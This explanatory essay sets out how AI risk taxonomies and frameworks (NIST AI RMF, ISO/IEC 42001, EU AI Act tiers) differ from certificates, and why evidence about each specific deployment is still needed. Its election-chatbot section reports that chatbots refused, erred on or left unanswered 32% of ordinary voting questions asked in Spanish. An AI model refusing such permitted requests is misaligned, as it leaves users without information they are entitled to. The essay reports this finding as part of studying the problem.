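If the experts had made the more specific prediction that prompt injection would cause the most recorded incidents, its rank of 12 would count against them, though the evidence would be limited because the interval runs from 4 to 18. A future survey could ask practitioners to estimate frequency and severity separately so that researchers could compare the frequency estimates with incident data.

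### How the list combines them

According to Lambros and Wilson, the 2026 list gives the expert vote a weight of 0.75 and the incident data a weight of 0.25. The weights apply to scores, not ranks, but averaging the ranks shows roughly how much the weights matter. A lower number means a higher priority.

| Weight of the expert vote | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13 |
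| 0.75 | 3.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 9.25 | 4.75 |
| 0 | 12 | 2 |

In this simplified version, prompt injection ranks ahead as long as the vote has more than about 45% of the weight. Lambros and Wilson gave the vote a weight of 0.75 because the list is meant to express practitioners' consensus and the incident data are noisy. Those are fair reasons, but no measurement showed that 0.75 gives the most accurate ranking.

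For three risks, including data and model poisoning, the incident data were too poor to use, so the vote alone determined their position. Readers who see that the list draws on thousands of incidents could easily overestimate how much those incidents influenced the order. Infosecurity Magazine noted the mismatch between incidents and ranking in its headline, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

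### A stable ranking can still be wrong

Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust", meaning that better classifiers would not change the result. They had four language models relabel the answer key's records under rules fixed in advance. None did better than the original classifier, whose ranking correlated closely with the answer key's (0.918, where 1 is identical order).

This is a useful check on the incident ranking, because it suggests that the order isn't due to one classifier's mistakes. It hardly tests the expert ranking, because the practitioners voted without using the classifier and the incident data have only a quarter of the weight in the final list.

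The check was also unlikely to find the most serious problems. All the models read records from the same databases, so agreement among them reveals nothing about incidents that were never recorded there. Three of the four have the same names as models in the original vote, and one person wrote the answers used to score them.

Stability over time is similarly ambiguous. Prompt injection has now ranked first for three years in a row, which could be because it is the greatest danger or because practitioners read last year's list before they vote, a bias that Lambros and Wilson acknowledge. Asking some practitioners to score the risks without seeing the old list, or recruiting people who have never used it, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

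## How a risk classification differs from a certificate

Few buyers have time to go through test results, incident counts and rankings for every product they consider, so many would rather see a certificate. Vendors sometimes offer a statement that only resembles a certificate. The developer of the pharmacy's chatbot might write on its website that the product is "aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". The pharmacy's managers, who know that NIST is a government agency, could easily assume that an official had checked the chatbot.

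### What a certificate contains

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The current edition of its vocabulary standard for this field, ISO/IEC 17000, added terms such as "object of conformity assessment", "independence", "decision" and "expiry" (ISO, 2020). The table shows what the main parts might look like on an invented certificate for the pharmacy's chatbot, and what a taxonomy's privacy category has in their place.

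| Part | On the certificate | In the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Version 3.2 of the chatbot, with prescription lookup switched on | None, because the category describes a kind of harm and not a product |
| Requirements | No more than one disclosure in 10,000 scripted attempts | A definition, with no pass mark |
| Independent assessor | A testing company with no stake in the chatbot | None, because anybody can apply the category |
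| Evidence | Test logs, and the assessor's decision about them | None |
| Scope | Text conversations in English with adult customers | The limits of the category, but no conditions of use |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or sooner if the model changes | A version date for the list, but a label never lapses |

The most important difference is that a risk classification sets no requirements, so an assessor has nothing to check a system against. A chatbot cannot pass or fail "compromise of privacy" until somebody turns that category into a requirement, such as a maximum leak rate under a particular test. Two people who agree on the category may still choose very different maximums.

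A test result isn't a certificate either. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object. A chatbot's leak rate of 0.5% is one such characteristic. To certify the chatbot, an assessor would also have to decide that 0.5% meets a stated requirement.

It also matters who does the assessment. *Attestation*, a page from the European data infrastructure project Gaia-X, quotes ISO/IEC 17000, which uses "declaration" for an organization's statement about its own product and "certification" for a third party's statement. A developer that runs its own privacy tests and publishes the results under MIT's headings has therefore made a declaration at most. Certifiers need checking too. Accreditation is the formal recognition of a certifier by another independent body, so a buyer who doesn't know a certifier can at least find out whether anyone has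 examined it.

A certificate can have all these parts and still be nearly worthless. If it only requires the developer to have a written privacy policy, an honest assessor could certify a chatbot that constantly leaks private data. The vocabulary standard also notes that an assurance of conformity doesn't by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. Still, a certificate gives the reader something definite to check. The people who write its requirements might use a taxonomy's categories to decide what to cover, or to state which risks they left out.

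### NIST's framework is voluntary guidance

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. An organization governs this work by setting policies and responsibilities, maps the context in which it will use a system, measures the risks, and manages them. Each function has categories and subcategories that describe outcomes.

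The framework is voluntary, and some organizations may apply only selected subcategories. Its actions "do not constitute a checklist". A companion document, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve the framework's outcomes, and NIST's *Playbook FAQ* repeats that the Playbook is "neither a checklist nor an ordered list of steps". Two companies can truthfully report that they use the framework even if one applied every subcategory and the other applied five.

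The framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is how much risk an organization is ready to bear. One subcategory calls for organizations to determine and document their own tolerances. Suppose one developer documents that it will accept a leak in one conversation out of 100, and another that it will accept one in a million. Both have done what the subcategory calls for. This is reasonable in guidance for organizations of every size and sector, but it means there is no NIST level of safety for a product to meet.

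NIST's plainest statement on certification is about its Cybersecurity Framework, which it describes as a "taxonomy of high-level outcomes". NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on that framework state that the agency doesn't certify or endorse related products, implementations or services, and has no plans for a conformity assessment program. The statement that NIST does not certify organizations or products against its AI framework comes from a vendor's page, *NIST AI RMF* by Modulos, which sells AI governance software.

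Modulos also claims that anyone who advertises "NIST AI RMF certification" must mean private training certificates. That seems too broad, because private bodies can also write requirements based on a framework and certify against those. The Responsible AI Institute describes a certification program that incorporates concepts from the AI RMF, along with other principles and legal requirements. ComplianceForge, which sells cybersecurity documents, advertises a scheme on its page *NIST CSF 2.0 Certification* in which outside assessors certify organizations using the controls of the Secure Controls Framework, a private catalog. The company discloses there that NIST has no certification program of its own.

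Private certification schemes with "NIST" in their names may be rigorous, but their owners set the requirements, so a buyer cannot learn what a certificate means by reading NIST's framework. Two such certificates could require quite different things.

NIST does test some models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency's new AI Technology Evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in select areas. A grade from that program would be evidence about a model, but a developer's use of NIST's framework is not. Readers will need to distinguish between the two because both now carry NIST's name.

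NIST also says on its *AI RMF 1.0* page that the framework is being revised, and that the White House asked in its 2025 AI Action Plan for the removal of references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. If NIST does this, a vendor could keep the words "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" on its website without changing its product, but readers would learn less from them because the framework would no longer mention misinformation. A claim of this kind should at least include the framework's version number.

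### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 differs in that organizations can be certified to it. The certificate applies to an organization's AI management system, which isn't a piece of software. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as covering policy, roles, objectives and continuous improvement.

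An auditor might confirm that the chatbot's developer has made somebody responsible for privacy, assesses new risks before a release, and investigates complaints and corrects what it finds. None of these checks requires a particular leak rate. MLCommons likewise says the standard doesn't specify the empirical metrics needed to show that a model performs within acceptable risk thresholds. MLCommons has a stake in this gap because it develops benchmarks, but its description is consistent with Irigoyen and colleagues' account.

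Amtivo, a certification business, states in its *Rules on claims you can make regarding certification* that ISO certification is about management systems, not products. It tells customers not to use their certification to endorse products. A chatbot from a certified developer could therefore leak information while one from an uncertified developer doesn't. If a certified company sells two chatbots, a buyer can't use the certificate to judge which is better.

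A buyer still has good reasons to want the certificate. A test result describes one version of a chatbot, and the developer may replace that version next month. A company with a working management system should notice that the change calls for a new test, and should have someone to respond when a patient reports a leak. If the pharmacy plans to rely on the vendor for years, such a system may matter as much as the current test score. The pharmacy would be sensible to ask for both the certificate and the test result, and to check that the certificate's scope includes the part of the company that makes the chatbot.

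MLCommons proposes a division of labor along these lines, in which ISO standards set objectives and procedures, while benchmarks supply the measurements. This works only if someone also decides what score is good enough, because procedures and measurements don't automatically determine that.

### The EU's risk tiers

In the EU AI Act, a classification has legal force, which makes it easier to mistake for a verdict. Irigoyen and colleagues call the Act's scheme a four-level risk taxonomy:

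| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, systems that manipulate vulnerable people | Prohibited |
| High risk | Hiring, credit, biometric identification, medical diagnostics | Extensive duties, including a conformity assessment |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duties to inform people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters, AI in video games | Few or no duties |

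The tier depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do. A chatbot that answers questions about a pharmacy's opening hours is in the limited tier, while a tool that ranks job applicants is in the high tier, even if both use the same language model. Lawmakers decided, without testing either product, that mistakes in hiring could do enough damage to justify more checks.

Placing a product outside the high tier is therefore not a finding that it is safe. A general chatbot that sometimes encouraged a suicidal user could still be in the limited tier, however badly it did on the self-harm tests described earlier. Under Article 6, a system used in one of the listed areas can also avoid the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider itself makes and documents that assessment. If the pharmacy's chatbot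 recommended doses, it might count as a medical device and could be high-risk for that reason, even if the developer thought of it as customer service.

A hiring tool is classified as high-risk from the day its developers start work, and it stays in that tier even after years of excellent results. It is therefore also a mistake to treat "high-risk AI" as a warning label. Once the duties apply, the tool may well come with much better evidence than a product in a lower tier, because the law requires its provider to produce that evidence.

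Under Canada's rules for automated decisions by the federal government, as Irigoyen and colleagues describe them, an official answers 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and the answers put the project at one of four levels. Level I requires only basic documentation. The requirements for Level IV, which might apply to immigration or parole decisions, include external peer review and a way for a person to override the system. Because the level determines how much checking the project needs, it can't also be the result of that checking.

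### Conformity assessment and the presumption of conformity

After a system is classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, the Act's equivalent of a certificate, before selling it in the EU. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

For most of the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, the provider assesses conformity itself, under a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that the system's design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and chargers. In ISO's vocabulary this is a declaration, so a CE marking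 on a hiring tool usually will not mean that an outsider has examined it.

A provider of biometric identification must have its system assessed by a "notified body", an organization designated by a government to do assessments, unless it has fully applied the relevant European standards. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedures in their own laws, which often involve a notified body. Certificates that notified bodies issue under the Act last at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment, whichever procedure the provider used.

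The presumption of conformity makes the assessment easier. "Accuracy" and "human oversight" are broad terms, so European standards organizations write detailed technical standards for them. If the European Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system built to that standard meets whichever of the Act's requirements the standard covers.

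Evidence can overturn a presumption. If a hiring tool followed the standard on data quality but still rejected nearly every applicant over 50, the authorities could investigate and conclude that it broke the law. Not every respected standard creates a presumption, either. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create one by itself, because ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard and the presumption comes from the reference in the Official Journal.

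Developers can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose models to demonstrate compliance (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2026), but signing the Code shows only that a developer promised to follow it.

The postponed duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 for the uses listed in the EU AI Act and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a vendor of hiring software advertised in December 2026 that it had "passed the EU's AI conformity assessment", it would be claiming to have met a duty that doesn't apply yet. The vendor might have prepared early, which would be to its credit. A buyer could find out by asking which requirements it used and who did the assessing.

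### A planned risk label for non-specialists

To give buyers something simpler, MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program in February 2026, with backing from the accounting firm KPMG and from Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The program has three parts: private benchmarks developers can use before a release, a framework for adapting the tests to other languages and industries, and a risk label.

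The label is meant to summarize benchmark results for decision-makers without technical training to use when they buy AI systems. At the time of the announcement, it was only a plan. MLCommons wrote that the program "aims to" produce it, and invited interested organizations to fill in a form. Yet in the same announcement, MLCommons told organizations that they could begin referring to AILuminate's "benchmarks and risk labels" when they assess vendors. They could refer to the benchmarks, which already had published grades, but they could not use the label to assess a vendor because it had not yet been designed.

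If the label appears as described, it would have several features of a certificate that a taxonomy lacks. It would apply to a specific system that had been tested, it would be based on that system's results on secret prompts, and someone other than the developer would run the official test. It would also make good use of a hazard taxonomy, since the twelve hazards determine the prompts' topics.

The announcement also set no minimum score, period of validity or rule for what happens when a developer updates its model. The program's independence is open to question, because Google and Microsoft back it and also sell AI systems that could carry the label. Such support is common in standards work and doesn't mean anyone will distort the results, but buyers would want to know who sets the thresholds and who can challenge them.

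Whatever its final form, the label could cover only what the benchmark measures. The current test for health advice doesn't check whether a dose is right, so a label based on it couldn't show that doses are right. This is a bigger problem for a label than for a benchmark report, because a label is meant to spare people from reading the report.

MLCommons compares its work to the New Car Assessment Program, which gives cars up to five stars based on crash tests. It reports that five-star cars went from a negligible share of one large market to more than 86% over several decades. That is encouraging, although the figure alone doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Star ratings help people choose between cars, but separate legal requirements determine which cars companies may sell. Similarly, a risk label could be good at helping people choose between AI systems without being able to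 determine which ones companies may sell.

### When the law rewards following a framework

Some laws treat a framework as much more than a set of headings and suggestions. This is the best objection to the view that a framework proves little about any product. If a company can defend itself in court by showing that it followed NIST's guidance, it seems odd to insist that following the guidance proves nothing.

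The clearest example is Texas's AI law, HB 149, which has applied since January 2026 and prohibits certain uses of AI, such as systems developed with the intent to incite self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it both discovers its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. A company that followed the profile but never looked for violations would not qualify on this ground. The defense is therefore narrower than Modulos suggests when it writes that alignment with NIST's framework supports a defense under this law.

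Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, had a similar structure. A company had a defense if it discovered and cured a violation, for instance through internal review or adversarial testing, and otherwise complied with NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, so a company would have to check the current text before relying on this defense.

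These provisions give frameworks legal weight and give companies a reason to do work they might otherwise skip. But NIST's profile is voluntary, and organizations may choose which parts to use, while the Texas defense depends on whether a company "substantially complies" with it. Since the profile sets no minimum, a court would have to decide how many of the suggested actions are enough. Because the law refers to the most recent version, the defense could also change whenever NIST revises the profile, even if Texas legislators do nothing.

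The objection is right about the law, but a legal defense of this kind depends on whether the company took reasonable care, which is what a sensible organization would do with the knowledge it had. Safety depends on what the product does to people. A careful developer may test thoroughly, follow every recommendation and still release a chatbot with a leak that nobody could have foreseen, while a careless developer may do nothing and happen to release one that doesn't leak. The careful developer deserves a defense more, even though only its customers had their data leaked.

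The defense also applies only to claims under HB 149, which only the Texas attorney general can enforce, so it wouldn't dispose of a negligence lawsuit by a patient who took a wrong dose. The framework might still matter in such a lawsuit. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's note on another NIST profile, warns that a voluntary document could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs assessing a company's diligence. A company that ignored the guidance might then have to explain why, but the court would still be judging the company's diligence.

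Bank supervision shows how a regulator can give weight to a classification without treating it as proof. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". Risk classification is one of the framework's 16 components, which also include testing, performance monitoring, and internal audit and independent challenge. An examiner who found a well-argued risk tier but no test results would still have most of the components left to evaluate.

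Illinois goes further than Texas. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit has an independent assessor and a date, so it is closer to a certificate than anything in the Texas defense. How much it shows about safety will depend on the standard the auditors use. If they check whether a company followed its own safety framework, a good report would show that it did, but readers would still have to judge whether the framework was strict enough.

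### Warnings and actual mistakes

Warnings against confusing guidance with certification are easy to find, but they don't show how often people make the mistake. One of the bluntest comes from outside AI and concerns ISO 20400, a guidance standard on sustainable purchasing. *ISO 20400 certification The facts* (2023) explains that, under ISO policy, organizations can be certified only to standards with specific, auditable requirements. It asks buyers not to request certificates from their suppliers and says that certificates offered against ISO 20400 "have no value". Presumably somebody had been offering or requesting them, but the warning doesn't document a case of a buyer being misled.

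Irigoyen and colleagues make a small mistake when they list ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 together under a heading marked "certifiable". ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on risk management, so nobody can be certified as conforming to it. The heading may be a slip, since their text claims only that organizations can certify a management system under ISO/IEC 42001. But a purchasing officer who copied the heading into a tender would be asking suppliers for a certificate that can't exist.

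Tenders can also require a certificate that applies to a person but is easily misread as covering more. In answers to bidders published by prostir.ua (2024), a Ukrainian website, the buyer confirmed that each team needed at least one specialist certified as a "NIST Cybersecurity Framework Lead Implementer". The requirement is reasonable, and nothing suggests that the buyer misunderstood it. But if the winning bidder later advertised that it had "NIST certification", it would be presenting one employee's qualification as a claim about the company or its products.

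In none of these examples did a vendor pass off an AI risk taxonomy as a certificate, or a regulator punish a vendor for doing so. The confusion is plausible, and the warnings suggest that people in the certification business take it seriously, but these cases can't show how common it is among buyers of AI.

### Wording that a reviewer can accept

Reviewers can prevent much of the confusion by insisting on precise verbs. Four phrases cover most legitimate claims:

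| Phrase | What the vendor is claiming | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "Organized by" | It used a taxonomy's categories as headings | The version of the taxonomy |
| "Mapped to" | It matched its own tests or controls to entries in a framework | The table of matches, and how close each one is |
| "Assessed against" | Somebody compared a named object with stated criteria | The criteria, the assessor's name, the date and the full results |
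| "Certified to" | An independent body decided that a named object met a standard's requirements | The certificate, with its scope and expiry date |

The phrases aren't successive levels of assurance. A vendor could hold a certificate for its management system without any assessment of its chatbot, or have an excellent assessment and no certificate. "Assessed against" also doesn't imply a pass, since a chatbot that leaked in 84% of trials was assessed too.

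"Aligned with" is harder to accept because it could mean any of the four. "Compliant with" is just as ambiguous, and it is especially odd for guidance that contains no requirements. A reviewer can ask the vendor to choose a phrase from the table. "Approved" and "endorsed" are usually wrong even for a company that holds a certificate, and Amtivo tells its customers not to claim that their certifier or its accreditor has approved or endorsed them. Amtivo's model sentence names the company, the standard, the certification body and the accreditor.

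Instead of "aligned with NIST", the developer of the pharmacy's chatbot might write: "We organized our risk report by the twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. An accredited body has certified our AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001 until March 2028. In October 2026, an outside laboratory assessed version 3.2 of the chatbot and found that it met our limit for leaks of personal data." This is much longer, but the managers could check every part of it.

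The managers should start with the certificate. Any claim that a company is "certified by ISO" is false, because ISO writes standards and leaves certification to others. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* directs readers to CertSearch, a global database set up by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). The forum closed at the start of 2026, and its old site, which still hosts IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), refers visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. CertSearch includes only accredited certificates, so if the developer's certificate isn't there, it could be forged, expired, unaccredited or missing from the records. The managers could then ask the developer who accredited its certifier, and confirm the answer with that accreditation body.

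## Why evidence about the particular system and setting is still needed

A clinic might want to buy the same chatbot as the pharmacy. Its managers could confirm the developer's certificate and read the laboratory's report on version 3.2, and both could be excellent. But the clinic would connect the chatbot to its own patient records, write its own instructions for it, and offer it to people who are ill and sometimes frightened. Neither the laboratory's tests nor the certificate covers that combination. Evidence about it is *local evidence*, which means evidence about the particular system, configuration, users and setting that somebody is making a decision about.

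### Five kinds of local evidence

The most familiar kind of evidence is a test of the configuration that people will use. A configuration includes the model's version, the deployer's instructions, the tools and records the system can reach, and any filters on its inputs or outputs. The user's account can also matter. *AI and Elections*, a 2026 report from the US nonprofit States United, describes tests of ChatGPT through a free account and of Google's AI both in an incognito session and through an account with a history of election-skeptic browsing. The products were inconsistent in directing people to their state's official election website under every condition, so the fault is unlikely to come from one unusual setting.

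Trials with actual users provide a second kind of evidence. People who write test questions tend to know what they are asking about, while a patient may ask about "the white one I take at night". A trial can also show what people do after they get an answer, such as whether they check a doubtful one with a nurse.

Logs and complaints show what happens after the trial ends. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). An estimate of how many voters might get a wrong answer that day would have been about ten times too low if based on the earlier share. People were also much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide about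 judicial races and ballot measures than about better-known contests.

Someone also has to check that the safeguards are turned on. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (August 2026) reported on an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic had disclosed in a risk report. A risk register with the entry "biological weapons: filtered" could have described the company's design correctly and still been wrong about those 133 million chats.

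The last kind is review by the people a system affects, who often know things that developers don't. A receptionist might point out that many of the clinic's older patients share a phone with a son or daughter, so a reminder that names a medicine could reveal a diagnosis to the family. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University notes that US federal agencies must engage affected people when designing AI systems, including when choosing how to reduce risks, although the guidance leaves the method to each agency.

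### From a category to a level of risk

The argument for collecting all this is short:

1. How likely and how severe a harm is depends on what people use a system for, who and where they are, how somebody has configured it, and whether its safeguards work.
2. A risk category fixes none of these things.
3. The same category therefore fits deployments with very different levels of risk, and it can't show the level for this one.

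The second premise follows from what a category is. "Compromise of privacy" has the same definition whether a chatbot has ten users or ten million. A taxonomy could include a narrower category, such as "a clinic's chatbot reveals a patient's HIV status", which would specify the use and some of the severity. It still wouldn't show whether a particular clinic had restricted access to its records.

The first premise could have been false, so it needs evidence. If a chatbot made the same mistakes in every setting and those mistakes always did the same damage, one good measurement would be enough for every buyer.

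### What people use it for

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest reason for needing this evidence, which is that the importance of a risk depends on how the model is used. Hallucination, in which a model makes things up, may be very important when the model summarizes web search results and irrelevant when someone is brainstorming for a story. Even among summaries, a false one of a contract could be serious, while a false one of a film review may matter little to the person who asked for it.

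Errors in the same risk category, made at the same rate, can have different consequences in different settings. If a model gets 2% of its summaries wrong, summarizing 1,000 film reviews would give 20 people a mistaken idea of a film, while summarizing 1,000 contracts might leave 20 clients not knowing when they could cancel.

Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM identify six sources of risk: the use case, the use, the context, the training data, the model and the prompt. In one of their examples, the use case is hiring, the use is analyzing videos of job interviews, and the context includes who sees the analysis. Sharing it outside the company would create further risks. Two companies that license the same model share the model and its original training data, but the other four sources can all differ. The researchers criticize existing taxonomies and benchmarks for not helping a company work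 out which risks are relevant to its own use. They offer examples rather than measurements, but an experiment is hardly needed to show that risk depends on how and where a model is used.

### How somebody has set it up

The effect of configuration is harder to judge without testing, as a study of voting information shows. Before the US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) asked seven AI products common questions from Google's autocomplete, and it published the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The products differed widely, with such errors in about a third of Claude's answers to these questions, compared with a quarter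 of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Rates like these could depend on how testers access a product. For example, a company might put a safeguard on its own website but not in the developer interface that other companies use to build its model into their products.

A test through the developer interface might then overstate the error rate for people who use the company's website. It could still give the best estimate for a county election office that built a voter assistant on that interface and added no safeguards of its own. The website's safeguards might make little difference to these errors, since a link to an official website doesn't correct a wrong date in the answer above it. To find out, researchers could submit the same questions through both interfaces in the same week and record which safeguards were active each time.

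A safeguard that a company has announced may not appear at all. In January 2024, OpenAI pledged to direct people with election questions to CanIVote.org, but none of the GPT-4 responses collected for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* mentioned the site. Shortly after the same test, Anthropic announced a trial of a pop-up for election questions, so the results were out of date for any users who saw it.

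A safeguard can also be in place and still not be enough. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots that produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. OpenAI and Anthropic had both advertised partnerships to supply trusted election information, but ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Checking that the chatbots were connected to the trusted information would have been useful, but finding these errors also required reading the answers.

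### Where it runs and who uses it

An answer about voting can be right in one place and wrong in another. States United points out that registration deadlines, mail ballot procedures and polling places differ between states, counties and precincts, and change with every election. Even if a chatbot answered every question correctly for Ohio, that would be very little evidence about its answers for Nevada.

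Risk also depends on who uses the system. When Innovating for the Public Good asked the same voting questions in English and Spanish, 32% of the Spanish questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones. A wrong answer can also harm some people more than others. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) tested five chatbots on voting with a disability and found incorrect information in over a third of the answers. It argued that the harms could be greater for these voters, partly because the rules on accessible voting are even more complicated than the ordinary ones.

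Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. On this measure, guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the figure in Michigan was 0.63.

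At the alert level the researchers examined, the model identified only 33% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalizations, and about 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis.

Some of the gap may come from measurement, because researchers can define sepsis differently and count predictions from different points in a patient's stay. The hospital's patients and its ways of recording care may also contribute. Lyons and colleagues later found that the model's performance also varied among nine hospitals in a single network (*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US*, 2023). These studies examined earlier versions of one product, so their findings may not apply to what hospitals use today.

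Even a model that performs equally well everywhere can be useful in one hospital and a nuisance in another. In Michigan it caught 33% of sepsis cases and correctly stayed silent for 83% of the other patients. If both figures stayed fixed, the share of alerts that were right would still depend on how common sepsis was:

| Patients who develop sepsis | True alerts per 10,000 patients | False alerts per 10,000 patients | Share of alerts that are right |
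|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 1,683 | 2% |
| 7% | 231 | 1,581 | 13% |
| 20% | 660 | 1,360 | 33% |

If only 2% of the alerts on a ward are right, nurses will probably learn to ignore them. A buyer can't work out from the developer's report which row applies, because the first column describes the buyer's own patients.

A system's surroundings also affect how much harm its mistakes do. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares this with Hurricane Katrina. The levee failures led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the harm. Similarly, a clinic's chatbot could correctly tell every patient with chest pain to call the nurse, but this would not help patients who called after the nurse's line closed at six.

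### Who judges the risk

Risk includes how severe a harm would be for specific people, so it matters who is asked to judge it. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) compared how different stakeholders might judge three AI systems, counting a conflict whenever at least two disagreed about whether something was a risk. Conflicts arose over 10 of 47 possible risks for a medical diagnosis assistant, 14 of 25 for a self-driving car and 20 of 30 for fraud detection software.

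However, these figures are weak evidence of how often real people disagree, because no patients, passengers or bank customers took part. A language model made up the list of stakeholders, and language models then predicted what each would consider a risk. The phrasing of the prompts could also create apparent disagreements. The researchers described each stakeholder's situation in several wordings and kept a risk only if it came up in every wording that produced any risks at all. A risk that came up in five out of six such wordings therefore counted as "not a risk" for that stakeholder.

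The study is more useful as a source of questions. In one of its illustrations, one stakeholder sees no risk as long as a human always reviews the decision, while another sees a risk despite the review. A clinic's manager could easily hold the first view, and a patient who has watched an overworked nurse click through warnings could hold the second. A form that simply records that there is human oversight would satisfy only the manager.

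Some survey evidence suggests that people who build AI and people who work with it want different things from it. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers and 197 US developers what an AI system should be like for 171 tasks, such as drafting a legal case. Participants chose between opposites, such as imaginative and practical. The two groups differed most on whether a system should be basic or precise, and on whether it should be fast or explainable, with developers leaning toward speed and efficiency. These are preferences, not judgments of risk, but a developer who prefers a fast system might accept errors that a lawyer would have to explain to a court.

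The researchers also attribute 83% of the workplace incidents they studied to systems whose traits differed from what workers wanted. This figure is much weaker evidence, because they used a language model to assess from news reports whether each incident would still have happened if the system had had the opposite trait.

Asking affected people makes it harder for the clinic's manager to treat one group's view as everybody's, but it doesn't settle what to do when those people disagree.

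### Borrowing results from somewhere else

Test results transfer between similar deployments, so a small clinic could reasonably object to repeating every test of a chatbot, just as doctors don't repeat every drug trial in their own surgeries. If another clinic in the same chain uses the same version, settings and record system, serves similar patients and has checked 10,000 answers, the error rate it found is probably a better guide than anything the small clinic could measure in a week.

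But the new clinic needs local evidence too, to show that the two are similar in the ways that affect the result. It could compare the settings line by line and then check a few hundred of its own chatbot's answers. If the other clinic found errors in 1% of answers and the new one finds them in 12 out of 300, or 4%, something important probably differs, and the managers should find out what before they rely on the larger study. A shared risk category doesn't help with this comparison, because almost any two chatbots share one.

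How well a result applies elsewhere also depends on the kind of result. The voting tests found chatbots relying on outdated or unreliable sources in many places, so any election office would be wise to check for that fault. An error rate measured for Missouri is much less likely to apply elsewhere.

### Harms too rare for one clinic to see

A second objection is that local samples are too small for the harms people fear most. If a clinic has 2,000 conversations in a year and no disasters, the 3/n rule lets it conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.15%. Large companies have the same difficulty with very rare events. In Anthropic's sample of 250,000 conversations, about 0.002% of US conversations contained requests that broke its election rules. That would be about five conversations even if the whole sample came from the US.

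The usual remedy is to combine records from many places. Fifty clinics of this size would have 100,000 conversations, and a year without incidents would lower the bound to 0.003%. Pooled records need a shared definition of what to count, which is one of the best reasons to have a taxonomy. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues could compare industries because they matched incidents to a standard US list of job tasks. They found that incidents in legal work tended to involve AI that was too imaginative, while those in human resources tended to involve AI that was too fast. A single law firm would rarely have enough incidents to notice such a pattern.

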